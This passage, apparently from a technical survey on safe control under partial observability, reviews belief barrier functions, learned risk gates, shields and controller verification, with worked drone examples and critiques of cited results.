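Vahs and colleagues then flew a small quadrotor through a U-shaped corridor. They added noise to its position readings and varied the noise and the reading rate between segments. With a risk limit of 5%, the quadrotor had no collisions in 20 flights, while a barrier that used only the estimated position failed to meet the limit. The quadrotor stopped in front of an obstacle in the last segment and took 5 to 10 seconds to get around it. Vahs and colleagues warn that a robot can get stuck in such places.

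In another test, the quadrotor measured only its velocity while a fan blew on it and a human operator tried to steer it out of a box, but it stayed inside. Without position readings, its uncertainty kept growing, and the filter held it closer and closer to the centre. The filter cannot do this indefinitely because, in a box 2 m wide, once σ exceeds 0.61 m, even a robot whose estimate is at the exact centre has more than a 5% chance of being beyond each wall.

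### Errors that depend on the position

The original belief barrier assumes that the sensor is equally noisy everywhere. Walia and colleagues replace the Kalman filter with one designed for errors proportional to the measured quantity. In their simulations, the sensor reads about 10% too high on average, and readings arrive only every ten seconds.

In the first simulation, a robot moves along a line towards a target at 6, with a boundary at 5. Over 100 runs, the robot got as far as 4.96 on average with the new filter and 4.64 with the ordinary one. It did not cross the boundary with either filter. The ordinary filter overestimated the position, so the robot stopped too early. If the sensor instead read 10% too low, the robot could cross the boundary, because it would be at 5.4 when it measured its position as 4.9.

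In the second simulation, a vehicle follows a wavy path between two boundaries. About 14% of the runs with the ordinary filter failed because the position estimate was so wrong that the vehicle could not recover, while none failed with the new filter. However, the new filter was given the exact error model, including the 10% bias, and the ordinary filter was given no information about the bias. Correcting the ordinary filter's readings for the bias might have removed much of the difference.

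### Staying where the position can be measured

A robot can also avoid places where its sensors work badly. Gessow, Thorne and Lopez (2024), in *Information Control Barrier Functions*, apply a barrier function to the quality of the position estimate. Many robots estimate their position by least squares, choosing the position that minimizes the sum of squared differences between predicted and actual measurements. The estimate is well determined if this sum rises steeply in every direction around that position, but if the sum is flat in some direction, many positions fit equally well.

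The curvature in the flattest direction is the smallest eigenvalue λ_min of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. The barrier function is

h(x) = λ_min(H(x)) − λ_s,

where H is the Hessian and λ_s is the smallest acceptable curvature. Suppose the drone measures its distance to two beacons, and the directions to them differ by an angle θ. Leaving out a constant factor, λ_min is 1 − |cos θ|. It equals 1 when the beacons are at right angles and 0 when the drone is on the straight line between them. On that line, a small sideways movement hardly changes either distance, so the drone can't detect it.

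A barrier function needs a derivative, but the smallest eigenvalue may not have one where two eigenvalues cross. Gessow and colleagues solve this either with smooth approximations or by adding barriers that keep the eigenvalues apart. In simulations with three beacons, both methods kept λ_min above its threshold, whether the robot measured distances or directions. Smoothing took less than 1 millisecond per step, compared with 19 to 36 milliseconds for the other method, and needed smaller control forces. The researchers did not test either method on a real robot.

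This barrier preserves a good position estimate but doesn't help a robot that starts without one. Such a robot has to gather information about its position, possibly by moving away from its goal.

### Separate controllers for the goal, information and safety

*Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability* (Vahs, Verhagen and Tumova, 2026) combines a belief barrier with a controller that seeks information. Its reach-avoid specification allows a small probability of failing to reach the goal and a small probability of entering the forbidden states. The design uses three controllers, which can run at different rates. Constrained tree search instead handles the goal, information and safety in one search with a single time step, so shortening the step to let the robot react faster also reduces how far ahead the search looks.

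1. The reference controller steers towards the goal as if the mean of the belief were the true position.
2. The information controller adjusts this control while the position is too uncertain.
3. The safety filter corrects the result if it is too dangerous.

The belief is a set of particles, so it doesn't have to be Gaussian. To measure uncertainty, the method sorts the particles by their distance from the mean. With 1,000 particles and a confidence of 99%, it takes the 991st smallest distance. Conformal prediction implies that the true position is within this distance of the mean with probability at least 0.99, provided the particles are independent draws from the true belief. The robot counts as localised when this 991st distance is below a chosen radius.

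The information controller relies on a Lyapunov function W, a measure of how far the belief is from being localised. It is positive until the robot is localised, and the controller must choose controls that reduce its expected value from one reading to the next. Writing down such a function for thousands of particles is very hard, so the researchers learn it by reinforcement learning. At each step, the learning agent pays a cost c of at least 1, which rises with the uncertainty, until the robot is localised. W is the expected discounted total of these costs under the best policy, so it satisfies

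W(b) = c + γ E[W(b′)], and therefore E[W(b′)] = (W(b) − c)/γ,

where b′ is the belief after the next reading. The expected value is lower than W(b) whenever W(b) is below c/(1 − γ), which is 100 for c = 1 and γ = 0.99.

This derivation holds only for the exact optimal values, but a neural network learns approximations. In a toy problem with two particles, the learned function met two versions of the required decrease at 95% and 98% of the sampled beliefs, respectively. The robot still localised itself in every simulation.

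The information controller picks the control closest to the reference control among those that reduce W fast enough. This encourages the robot to gather information on its way to the goal. W depends on the surroundings but not on the goal, so the researchers could reuse it without retraining when they changed the task from reaching a goal to flying in circles.

### From one reading to a whole run

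For each particle, the safety filter records the lowest value of h since the last reading. It ranks the particles by this value and ignores a few of the worst, keeping the best 991 of 1,000 when the accepted risk is 1% per interval. It then solves a quadratic program in which each remaining particle must satisfy its own barrier condition, adjusted for random motion. If the program always has a solution, the true state stays safe until the next reading with probability at least 0.99.

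For a risk of δ in each interval between readings, the paper bounds the probability of staying safe over M readings by

Pr(safe throughout) ≥ (1 − δ)^M.

To keep the total risk at 5% over M readings, the risk per interval δ must satisfy (1 − δ)^M = 0.95, so δ = 1 − 0.95^(1/M). For 50 readings, δ can be at most about 0.1%. The paper prints a different formula, which raises the accepted risk to the power 1/M instead of the probability of safety. That formula would allow a risk of 5.8% per interval, which guarantees only a 5% probability of staying safe over 50 readings, instead of 95%.

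Smaller risks also require more particles. Conformal prediction needs at least (1 − δ)/δ of them, which is 975 here. With exactly 975, the filter can't ignore any particle, so a single outlier near the fence could stop the drone, whereas with 8,000 it could ignore seven.

The bound gets weaker as readings become more frequent. If the risk is 1% per interval, the guarantee over ten seconds is 61% with five readings per second. With 50 readings per second, it is under 1%, although the robot has more information. The designer would have to reduce δ to compensate.

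### What the bound assumes

For the safety bound to hold, the particles must be independent draws from the true belief. Vahs and colleagues acknowledge that this is true only in the limit of infinitely many particles. It also requires a correct model. The conformal shield in the previous section used labelled images, which are evidence about the real sensor. But here the particles come from the robot's own model, so if the model understates the sensor's errors, the bound will be wrong.

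The quadratic program must also have a solution at all times. This can fail if the motors are too weak, or if some particles are safe only if the robot moves left and others only if it moves right. A robot that is very uncertain of its position may also have no safe way to move. In one simulated task, the researchers had to raise the accepted risk from 1% to 10% per interval because otherwise the robot would not have moved from its starting belief.

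The most questionable assumption is that a new reading never turns a safe belief into an unsafe one. The 2023 paper calculated a 9% chance of this for a belief at the edge of the safe set. Such a jump can't be ruled out in general, because the average risk after a reading equals the risk before it. If the risk is at the limit and some readings would lower it, others must raise it above the limit, as the reading "4" did for the drone in the earlier sections. Vahs and colleagues report that they never observed such a jump in their simulations or experiments. A margin like the one in the 2023 paper would make such jumps less likely, but the 2026 bound doesn't include one.

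### Results in simulation

The researchers compared their design with CPOMCPOW and CPFT-DPW, the two tree-search planners for continuous readings. In their version of LightDark, the robot starts anywhere between −10 and 10 and has to reach a goal around 0. Positions of 10 or more are forbidden, but readings are most accurate right at that boundary. In Antenna, a robot on a plane measures only its distance to an antenna. The table gives three percentages, each out of 100 runs: how often the robot reached the goal, how often it stayed safe, and how often it did both.

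| Controller | LightDark: goal | safe | both | Antenna: goal | safe | both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPOMCPOW, time step 1 | 72 | 69 | 40 | – | – | – |
| CPOMCPOW, time step 0.1 | 52 | 86 | 47 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| CPFT-DPW, time step 1 | 90 | 35 | 35 | – | – | – |
| CPFT-DPW, time step 0.1 | 66 | 79 | 56 | 0 | 99 | 0 |
| Reference only | 51 | 100 | 51 | 53 | 37 | 33 |
| Reference and safety filter | 51 | 100 | 51 | 5 | 98 | 5 |
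| Reference and information | 100 | 3 | 3 | 97 | 41 | 40 |
| All three | 99 | 100 | 99 | 95 | 98 | 95 |

On LightDark, both planners were safer with the short time step but reached the goal less often, which supports the argument for separate rates. One sentence in the paper mistakenly states the opposite effect.

The comparison with the planners is not entirely fair. The planners solve a different problem, limiting expected cost, and ran with settings from an earlier paper. Their reward was the negative distance to the goal, so moving away from the goal to gather information reduced it. The new design had a controller trained in the same environment. The results for its separate parts are better evidence, because they differ only in which controllers were active. On Antenna, the safety filter alone kept the robot safe but almost never let it reach the goal. The information controller alone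 usually got the robot to the goal, but in more than half the runs it went through the forbidden region.

### When safety and information gathering conflict

In the third task, Bumper, the robot can locate itself only by bumping into walls, and its bump sensor is wrong 1% of the time. The designer chooses how much W must fall, on average, at each reading. If the required drop is small, the robot can postpone gathering information and take a more direct route.

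| Required fall in W per reading | Reached goal | Stayed safe | Path length (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96% | 97% | 7.2 |
| 1 | 96% | 97% | 7.1 |
| 0.4 | 97% | 88% | 4.2 |
| 0.1 | 82% | 89% | 3.1 |

The shorter paths had about four times as many violations. The safety filter was active in every row, but with a 10% risk per interval it guarantees only a 0.5% chance of staying safe over 50 readings, so all these results are consistent with the guarantee. With the lowest requirement, the theoretical upper bound on the average number of readings needed to localise the robot is 800, but each run ended after 50.

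The two controllers can also block each other. In one run, the robot bumped into the right-hand wall, and its belief split into separate groups of particles, some of them already in the goal region. The reference controller commanded a move up and to the right, but this would have taken many particles through the forbidden region. The safety filter stopped the robot, which stayed there until time ran out.

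W stops falling when this happens, so Vahs and colleagues use the stall as a warning signal. If the robot gains no information for more than a second, the information controller ignores the goal and chooses the direction that reduces W fastest. In this example, the robot then freed itself and reached the goal. They acknowledge that this does not guarantee an escape from every conflict. A single quadratic program for both conditions would make this mechanism unnecessary, but it would have to enforce both at the same rate.

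### A floating robot that bumps into walls

The hardware test used a robot that floats on air bearings over a smooth floor to imitate weightlessness in two dimensions. It represented a spacecraft robot whose cameras have failed and which has to find its way to a repair station. The robot detected impacts with an accelerometer and gyroscope, but its velocity estimate came from a motion-capture system with added noise, so it did not navigate entirely with its own sensors. The information controller ran 10 times a second and the safety filter 50 times a second, with 8,000 particles. The researchers trained W only in simulation.

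In one run, the station was behind a narrow corridor. The robot first bumped into the top wall, which reduced its vertical uncertainty enough to pass through the corridor safely. A second bump, 41 seconds into the run, reduced its horizontal uncertainty enough to confirm that it had arrived. In another layout, the robot started from two different positions with the same initial belief. A single bump was enough from one position, but from the other the robot also hit the left wall and had to return to the top wall before continuing to the goal.

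The robot reached its goal safely in all three runs, but three runs are far too few to estimate a failure rate. The theoretical bound also requires many particles for a run this long. If readings arrive ten times a second, a 40-second run has 400 of them, and keeping the total risk to 5% means keeping the risk in each interval to about 0.013%. That takes at least 7,800 particles, slightly fewer than the robot had.

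## Risk estimates learned from experience

Shields and barrier functions need a model of how the agent moves and what its sensors report. An agent without a model can still log what it observed, what it did and whether a violation followed. A learning algorithm can use this log to predict how likely each action is to cause a violation soon, and a gate can block or replace actions whose predicted risk exceeds a chosen limit. ConstrainedZero's network makes similar predictions, but for a tree search that needs a simulator.

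After enough flights with one reading each, the drone could estimate from its log that going forward after "4" takes it outside the fence 31% of the time, compared with 3% after "3". A gate with a threshold of 0.25 would then block going forward after "4". The drone doesn't need a map of cells to make this estimate, but it has to fly outside the fence many times first.

### A gate on predicted risk

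*Action-Conditioned Risk Gating for Safety-Critical Control under Partial Observability* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies such a gate to insulin dosing and robot navigation. Its controller uses a summary of recent history instead of a belief. For insulin, the summary contains the current glucose reading, its trend, the last dose and an estimate of how much insulin is still active. The default window is eight three-minute steps. The controller makes each decision in three stages.

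1. Predict the risk ρ of every available action from the summary.
2. Estimate the long-run reward of each action with five separately trained critics. Combine the highest estimate Q⁺ and the lowest Q⁻ into (1 − ρ)Q⁺ + ρQ⁻.
3. Discard every action with ρ above 0.25 and take the one with the highest combined value. If none is left, take the action with the lowest ρ.

If the estimates for an action range from 6 to 10 and its risk is 0.2, its combined value is 9.2. If all five critics' estimates are 10, the value is 10 whatever the risk, so step 2 adds caution only when the estimates differ. The fallback in step 3 ensures that the controller always has an action to take, but that action may be very risky. Training also subtracts a multiple of ρ from the reward, so safety and reward are not fully separate.

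The training labels record whether a violation, or a domain-specific sign of danger, followed within a "short" horizon, whose length the paper doesn't give. The paper's mathematical analysis covers only one step. For insulin, a step is three minutes, but a dose acts with a delay and can cause low glucose much later. In 98% of decisions, the predictor put the action on the same side of the threshold as a score calculated from the actual next reading. This is weak evidence, because glucose changes little in three minutes. Liu and colleagues describe the check as a test against the controller's own target, not an independent clinical measure.

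The controller was trained for 30 simulated days and tested for 14 on ten virtual patients. The table gives the percentage of time that glucose was in range (70 to 180 mg/dL), too low, or too high. PID is a standard feedback controller, and PPO is a common reinforcement learning algorithm, used here without a safety mechanism.

| Controller | Adults: in range | low | high | Adolescents: in range | low | high |
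|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PID | 80.4 | 9.7 | 10.0 | 66.6 | 20.3 | 13.1 |
| PPO | 77.3 | 2.2 | 20.5 | 65.7 | 13.8 | 20.5 |
| Safe-PPO | 76.0 | 1.9 | 22.1 | 66.3 | 13.3 | 20.4 |
| Belief-based planner | 74.4 | 11.6 | 14.0 | 56.9 | 10.0 | 33.1 |
| Risk gate | 82.0 | 4.2 | 13.8 | 71.6 | 11.2 | 17.2 |

The gate kept glucose in range for longer than any other method, including two baselines that the table omits. It also took 4.4 milliseconds per decision, compared with 62 for the planner. But adults spent almost twice as much time with low glucose under the gate as under plain PPO, and low glucose is the violation in the paper's own analysis. Besides the learned gate, the method used a rule-based teacher to choose doses early in training and fixed rules to withhold insulin when glucose was clearly low or falling.

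On two navigation tasks from Safety-Gym, the gate earned more reward per unit of cost than ten other methods. Its average costs were 37 and 106, compared with 110 and 278 for PPO. Both of the gate's costs exceed the usual budget of 25, the second by a factor of four. PCPO, a constrained learning method, had costs of only 6 and 52 but earned much less reward. Two of the baselines have results that are identical to the last digit on both tasks, so they may not be separate runs.

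The paper also proves that if every risk estimate is within ε of the truth and some action passes the threshold, the chosen action's true risk is at most the threshold plus ε. It assumes that ε shrinks to zero with more data. That assumption can fail when the estimate uses only a window of history, because an earlier reading of "4" outside the window stays missing however many flights are logged.

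### How many tries a low estimate needs

Suppose the drone makes 20 moves per flight and its operator accepts a 5% risk per flight that it will leave the fence. The risk per move can then average at most 0.25%. The predictor estimates the risk of one kind of move at 0.1%, and the operator wants to check this against the log.

| Tries without a violation | Highest risk consistent with them (95% confidence) |
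|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,200 | 0.25% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% |

So 1,200 tries without a violation would be enough to show that the risk is below 0.25%. But if the true risk is 0.1%, the operator has only a 30% chance of getting that result. With about 7,000 tries, the operator has a 90% chance of showing that the risk is below 0.25%, but the drone will leave the fence about seven times. Hoeffding's inequality, which Liu and colleagues use to illustrate their estimation error, would require about 295,000 tries to estimate the risk to within 0.25 percentage points, because it does not account for violations being rare.

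These numbers apply to a single kind of move, with independent tries. A month of insulin dosing involves 14,400 decisions. If they are spread evenly over 100 combinations of situation and dose, each combination gets 144 tries, and even if none of those violates the constraint, the results are still consistent with a risk of 2%. A neural network can pool data from similar situations, but this helps only if the situations it treats as similar are also similarly dangerous.

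A risk estimate can also be right on average but useless for deciding which moves to block. Suppose one move in 100 takes place near the fence and has a 10% risk, while all other moves are safe. A predictor that outputs 0.1% for every move has the correct average, but it underestimates the risk near the fence by a factor of 100. A log of 1,000 moves would contain about ten near the fence, and there is a 35% chance that all ten ended safely.

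The gate also affects its own data, because once it blocks an action, the log gets no new examples of that action. A false alarm may therefore never be corrected. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds a shield from a model learned during training. The shield allows actions until experience suggests they are unsafe. When the agent explored only allowed actions, it eventually stopped trying new ones after the shield had found one acceptable route. The algorithm's random exploratory moves therefore ignore the shield, which provides new data but leaves those moves unprotected.

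### Never making the same mistake twice

A simpler approach is to keep a list of catastrophic mistakes. In *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects*, Shperberg, Liu and Stone (2022) store each state-action pair that led to a catastrophe in a table. Their shield blocks every pair in the table, so the agent makes each mistake at most once. Agents can also share a table, so that none repeats a mistake another has made.

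The method, ShieldPPO, was tested on a grid where some tiles may be covered with invisible lava. The reward is 10 for reaching the goal and -1,000 for stepping into lava. ShieldPPO never repeated a mistake and was the only method that reliably learned the best route. Two versions of a risk-averse method made fewer mistakes, but only because they almost never moved. When ten agents shared a table, they learned the best route about ten times faster than with separate tables.

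The method assumes that the world is discrete, that the table fits in memory, and that the agent is told which action was the mistake. Shperberg and colleagues call these assumptions strong. The last is hard to satisfy because the mistake may come long before the accident. For example, a drone that flies too fast to stop makes its mistake seconds before it crosses the fence. The researchers suggest using a simulator to trace accidents back to the mistake, or asking experts to investigate them, as they do after aviation accidents.

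Hidden states are also a problem, because the table lists true states. A drone that doesn't know whether it is in cell 4 can't use an entry for "forward from cell 4". The agents in the test saw only a 5 × 5 window, but they also received their position relative to a fixed goal and an indicator of the lava layout, so very little of the information needed to use the table was hidden from them.

### Shields inside a learned world model

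*Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?* (He, León and Belardinelli, 2021) presents latent shielding, which replaces the designer's model with a learned one. One neural network predicts how each action will change a latent state like Safe SLAC's, and another predicts whether a latent state is a violation. Before the agent acts, the shield samples up to 20 possible futures, looking two steps ahead in one task and six in the other. If too many contain a violation, the shield checks other actions, and if it finds no safe one, the agent acts at random.

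An untrained shield might label every state unsafe and stop the agent from exploring, so He and colleagues left the shield off at first and introduced it later. They compared this delayed shield with no shield and with a shield that looks ahead in the real simulator. The tasks were a grid with unsafe squares and a car that must stop at a cliff edge, with controls that sometimes stick.

| Task | Violations during training: no shield | latent | simulator | Violations per test episode: no shield | latent | simulator |
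|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed grid | 2,306 | 1,262 | 0 | 2.25 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Changing grid | 15,309 | 14,018 | 0 | 33.7 | 4.5 | 0 |
| Cliff, controls stick 10% of the time | 90 | 58 | 24 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cliff, controls stick 50% of the time | 158 | 92 | 80 | 0.54 | 0.18 | 0.22 |

The latent shield greatly reduced violations in the grid tests, but on the changing grid it prevented only 8% of violations during training. Sampling also introduces errors. Even with a perfect world model, a shield using 20 samples and a threshold of 0.15 would allow an action with a 25% risk about 23% of the time. The cliff task is a poor test of partial observability because the agent observes its exact distance and speed.

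*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) adds a backup policy trained only to avoid violations. Its shield allows an action if the backup policy could take over afterwards and keep the risk below a limit for that step. The limits for all steps add up to the limit for the whole run. The proofs cover finite environments in which the agent sees the state. When the shield learns the transition probabilities, the visits needed to each state-action pair grow roughly as (H/ε)²|S|, where H is the number of steps the shield looks ahead, ε is the allowed error and |S| is the number of states. For 20 steps and an error of 0.25%, this expression equals 64 million times the number of states.

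RECREG therefore has no guarantee for a POMDP as such. A separate version for camera images uses a latent state that summarises the history. Its guarantee holds only if the learned dynamics are accurate enough. In the video game Seaquest, where one rule required a submarine to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver, this version earned more reward than the other methods and had a low violation rate.

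### Checking the situation before the action

Learned safety checks can also block too many actions. *Enhance Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Representation Learning* (Doan, Le and Ta, 2025) starts from an earlier method that learns from related tasks which actions are usually bad. The earlier method labels an action unsafe if its value is below the average for that state, so it labels some actions unsafe in almost every state, even far from any hazard.

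One solution is to check the situation before checking the action. An encoder trained with a contrastive loss places images of safe situations close together and far from images of unsafe ones. The agent keeps up to 100 encoded images of situations where something went wrong, and it checks its proposed action only when the current encoded image is close to a sample of these.

In three grid worlds with lava, the earlier method stayed near the start and earned no reward, while the new one reached the goal. The new method had more violations than the earlier one but far fewer than agents without a safety check. The agent saw the whole grid, so the experiment doesn't test hidden hazards, although Doan and colleagues describe the problem as a POMDP.

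### Hazards the data do not reveal

Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, tested hidden hazards on a real robot arm. In one task, the arm had to lift a pan of wax off a hotplate before the wax overheated. A learned filter that used only a colour camera failed in 17 of 20 trials, whereas one that also had an infrared camera succeeded every time. Overheating could still be identified from colour images with 87% accuracy, but those images removed only 22% of the uncertainty about it, compared with 80% for infrared.

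In the other task, the robot tilted an opaque bottle that might contain rice. Using only the colour camera, the model estimated a spill probability below 20% for more than half of the movements that caused a spill. The bottle had been empty in half the training runs but was full in every test, so even a predictor that was right on average could have been too optimistic here. A designer's POMDP would list "full" and "empty" as separate states and keep both in the belief, but a learned latent state may not represent the difference. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) points out that when a safe and an unsafe state share one latent state, the filter must treat them the same way.

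Kim and colleagues improved safety with two changes, each of which made the robot more cautious. They trained with the extra sensor even when the robot would later use only the colour camera, and they made the filter stricter where its predictions were poor.

Learned risk estimates can also fail in unfamiliar situations. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) describes how a world model can wrongly predict safe outcomes in situations its training data did not cover, so that the filter fails to prevent even known kinds of failure. *When World Models Lie* (2026) proposes comparing each predicted latent state with the one inferred from the next observation. As recent errors grow, the filter guards against the worst case over a wider range of latent states. This can help when errors build up gradually, but not when the first bad prediction leads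 straight to a crash.

### The case for learning anyway

Defenders of learned shields reply that an accurate model is often unavailable. He et al. argue that handwritten models are difficult to provide for complex environments and contain errors and human biases. They accept that their agent must visit unsafe states to learn which states are unsafe, and that their method loses the formal guarantee.

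The wax experiment supports learned risk estimates. The filter worked in all 20 trials once it had a suitable sensor, and nobody had to write equations for melting wax. The insulin results are weaker support because, although the belief-based planner did worse than the gate overall, the comparison doesn't separate the effect of its patient model from that of its planning. Model-based shields can also be impractical. For example, the belief-support shield stopped almost every TaxiNet run at the start.

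Heck and colleagues note that their proven shields can still use a learned model if it comes with formal guarantees of its accuracy, but obtaining those guarantees can take millions of samples. A simulator can provide examples of violations without real crashes, and it is often easier to build than a full list of transition probabilities. But a simulator is itself a model, and a gate trained in one without gusts has no examples of their effects.

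## Verifying a policy before it is used

An operator can also check a finished policy before its first flight. This verification can cover every possible run, because a fixed policy determines what the agent would do in each one, whereas a shield has information only about the current run.

### What an algorithm can decide

Verification questions about finite-state controllers, whose memory is a fixed set of nodes, are easier to answer than those about policies in general.

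| Question | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Is some policy certain to satisfy a reach-avoid specification? | decidable, EXPTIME-complete |
| Can some policy reach the goal with probability above 0.95, with no time limit? | undecidable |
| Can some controller with a given number of memory nodes do so? | decidable, NP-hard |
| Does this particular controller do so? | solvable in polynomial time |

The first question is decidable because there are only finitely many belief supports. "EXPTIME-complete" means that an algorithm can answer it in exponential time, and that no algorithm can answer every case in polynomial time. A method could still be fast on many POMDPs. Carr and colleagues noted in 2022 that practical methods exist, such as the solver-based search described earlier.

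Madani, Hanks and Condon proved in 1999 that no algorithm can answer the second question correctly for every POMDP. A program could search for policies that succeed with probability above 0.95 within 10 steps, then 20, and so on. It will eventually find one if one exists, but otherwise it may run forever. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023) concludes that every method for finding such policies must be incomplete, so it can fail even when a suitable policy exists. But an operator who already has a controller only needs an answer to the last question in the table.

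### From a controller to a Markov chain

A finite-state controller has one rule that chooses an action from the current memory node and observation, and another that chooses the next node. Once the controller is fixed, each pair of a true state s and a memory node n has fixed probabilities for the next pair. The pairs therefore form a Markov chain, which is an MDP with no choices left. Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write the probability of moving from (s, n) to (s′, n′) as

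η(n′ | n, z) · Σₐ δ(a | n, z) T(s, a, s′),

where z is the observation in state s, δ gives the probability of each action and η the probability of each next node. A noisy sensor fits this formula if the state includes the latest reading.

A model checker is a program that computes the probability x(s, n) of ever breaking the rule from each pair (s, n). It sets x to 1 if s is forbidden and to 0 if the chain can't reach a forbidden state from that pair. For every other pair, x is the average of its values at the next pairs, weighted by the probability of moving to each one. This gives one linear equation per pair. The calculation doesn't need a belief, because it covers every true state the agent could be in.

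Carr, Jansen and Topcu note in *Task-Aware Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2021) that model checking can handle Markov chains with billions of states. PRISM and Storm are two widely used model checkers.

### A drone with two memory nodes

Suppose the drone flies in still air and starts with its usual 10% chance of being in cell 4. Its controller hovers until it gets two readings of "3" in a row, then goes forward and ends the flight. The controller starts in node A and is in node B when the latest reading was "3".

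| Node | After "3" | After "4" |
|---|---|---|
| A | stay, switch to B | stay, remain in A |
| B | go forward | stay, switch to A |

This controller looks safe, because two initial readings of "3" lower the risk of going forward to 0.7%. But if the drone is in cell 4, the sensor reads "3" with probability 0.2, and the equations are

x_A = 0.2 x_B + 0.8 x_A,

x_B = 0.2 · 1 + 0.8 x_A.

The first equation gives x_A = x_B, and the second then makes both equal to 1. A drone in cell 4 is certain to leave the fence, because it hovers until the sensor has been wrong twice in a row and then goes forward. This takes 30 readings on average, while a drone in cell 3 goes forward after about three readings. The overall risk is 10%, the same as for going forward without readings.

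Changing one entry in the table solves this. If the reading in node A is "4", the drone now gives up, moves back one cell and ends the flight. The first equation becomes x_A = 0.2 x_B, so x_A = 0.04/0.84 = 0.048, and the overall risk falls to 0.48%. The drone safely moves forward on 69% of flights and gives up on almost all the rest.

### Controllers from neural networks

Finding a good controller is harder than checking one. Deep reinforcement learning can find good policies for large POMDPs, but it usually stores them in recurrent networks, whose continuous memory can take infinitely many values. Carr, Jansen and Topcu convert such a network into a finite-state controller in five steps.

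1. Compute a good policy for an agent that sees the state, simulate it, and train a recurrent network to imitate its actions from the observations alone.
2. Insert a second network that rounds the memory to k numbers, each −1, 0 or 1. This leaves at most 3ᵏ memory nodes.
3. Run the modified network many times and record its actions and the changes between nodes. These records define the controller.
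4. Combine the controller with the POMDP and check the resulting Markov chain.
5. If the check fails, find the pairs of state and node that contribute to the failure. If the controller's actions there are close to random, train the network on more examples from those states. Otherwise, allow more memory nodes.

The proof applies to the controller, not the original network, so the operator has to deploy the controller. The method found controllers that met their specifications on POMDPs with up to millions of states. An earlier version of the method, described in *Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for POMDPs Under Temporal Logic Constraints* (2020), came within 2% of the optimal values on benchmark problems.

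One weakness is that the network learns from an agent that sees the state. In cell 3, such an agent would send the drone forward immediately, so its examples would never show the drone hovering there to get a reading. Carr and colleagues acknowledge that ignoring partial observability in this way gives suboptimal policies.

Hudák and colleagues instead train the recurrent network by reinforcement learning on observations. They then train a second network, whose memory can take only a chosen number of values, to imitate it. Training took about 23 minutes on a laptop processor, and extracting the controller took another 2 to 8. The table compares success probabilities with those of SAYNT, a planner that uses the full model and had 30 minutes per task.

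| Task | States | SAYNT | Network (simulated) | Extracted controller (verified) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept | 130,000 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Evade | 314,000 | 0.58 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Drone | 520,000 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.58 |

The extracted controllers had only three memory nodes and performed almost as well as the networks. SAYNT did better on a rock-collecting task with 11,000 states and about equally well on a maze with 4,800 states.

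A verified controller can still be unsafe. In the last row, model checking proves that the controller fails 42% of the time. The training reward had no penalty for failure because penalties usually made the policies too cautious. A designer with a separate safety rule would have to use the same Markov chain to compute the probability of breaking that rule.

### When the probabilities are uncertain

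The drone's risk of 0.48% depends on the sensor being right exactly 80% of the time. If its accuracy could be anywhere from 70% to 90%, the worst-case risk would be 1.1%. Cubuktepe, Jansen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Finite-State Controllers for Uncertain POMDPs*, search for controllers that meet a requirement for every combination of probabilities within given intervals.

One algorithm starts with a controller, approximates the problem near it with a linear program, and solves that program to get the next controller. It then checks the new controller exactly against all the probabilities in the intervals. This check prevents the algorithm from accepting a bad controller, although the approximation can make it miss a good one.

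In one test, a spacecraft chose among 36 orbits to avoid other objects. The models had between 36,000 and 349,000 states, and the algorithm ran for about 20 minutes. Letting the probabilities vary raised the risk of a close encounter by up to 60 percentage points for controllers designed for fixed probabilities. Memory also helped, and in an example run a controller with five memory nodes changed orbit 4 times, compared with 17 for one without memory.

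Hudák and colleagues consider a different kind of uncertainty, in which the true model is one of a finite list and the agent isn't told which. They call this a hidden-model POMDP. Their algorithm trains a network, extracts a controller from it and uses a verification tool to find the model on which that controller performs worst. It then adds this model to the training set and repeats.

On a drone task with 3,200 possible models and 44,000 states, the average worst-case success probability after an hour was 0.59, compared with 0.01 for an earlier method called RFPG. RFPG was limited to one memory node on this task because it couldn't finish its first iteration with more. RFPG did better on the two smallest problems, with 86 and 380 states. When Hudák and colleagues chose the training models at random instead, the controller's worst-case performance was much lower than the network's training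 results suggested.

### Checking the network itself

An operator may prefer to deploy the original network because the extracted policy can perform worse. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) lists verifying recurrent policies under partial observability as an open challenge. These policies are hard to verify because the same observation can lead to different actions depending on the network's memory, and most possible memory values never occur in practice.

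Marzari and Marchesini (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, prove that computing the exact share of memory values that lead to a violation is #P-hard, which makes it infeasible for large networks. They estimate this share by sampling instead. During training, they record which memory values occur in each state and train a classifier to recognise them. They then draw random memory values, keep those that the classifier accepts and count how often the network chooses a bad action.

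On an 8 × 8 navigation grid, 13% of the accepted memory values led to collisions. Sampling produced this estimate in a fraction of a second, while an exact method took about 18 minutes to produce the same figure. Without the classifier, the estimate was 21%, because it included memory values that never occur.

The 13% gives a memory value that almost never occurs the same weight as a common one, so it isn't the probability of a collision in use. The proof of the error bound also seems to have a gap. It treats a share of the accepted memory values as a share of all memory values, but the classifier accepted only about one in eight values on the navigation tasks.

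### Certificates for beliefs

A barrier certificate can prove that a limit holds for every belief the agent could reach, without listing those beliefs. It uses a function B that has three properties and depends on the belief, and on the memory node if the controller has one.

1. B is zero or negative at every starting belief.
2. B is positive at every unacceptable belief.
3. If B is zero or negative now, it stays so after every action the policy could take and every observation that could follow.

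The belief therefore stays acceptable however long the run lasts. The sign convention is the opposite of the one for control barrier functions, and the policy here is fixed in advance.

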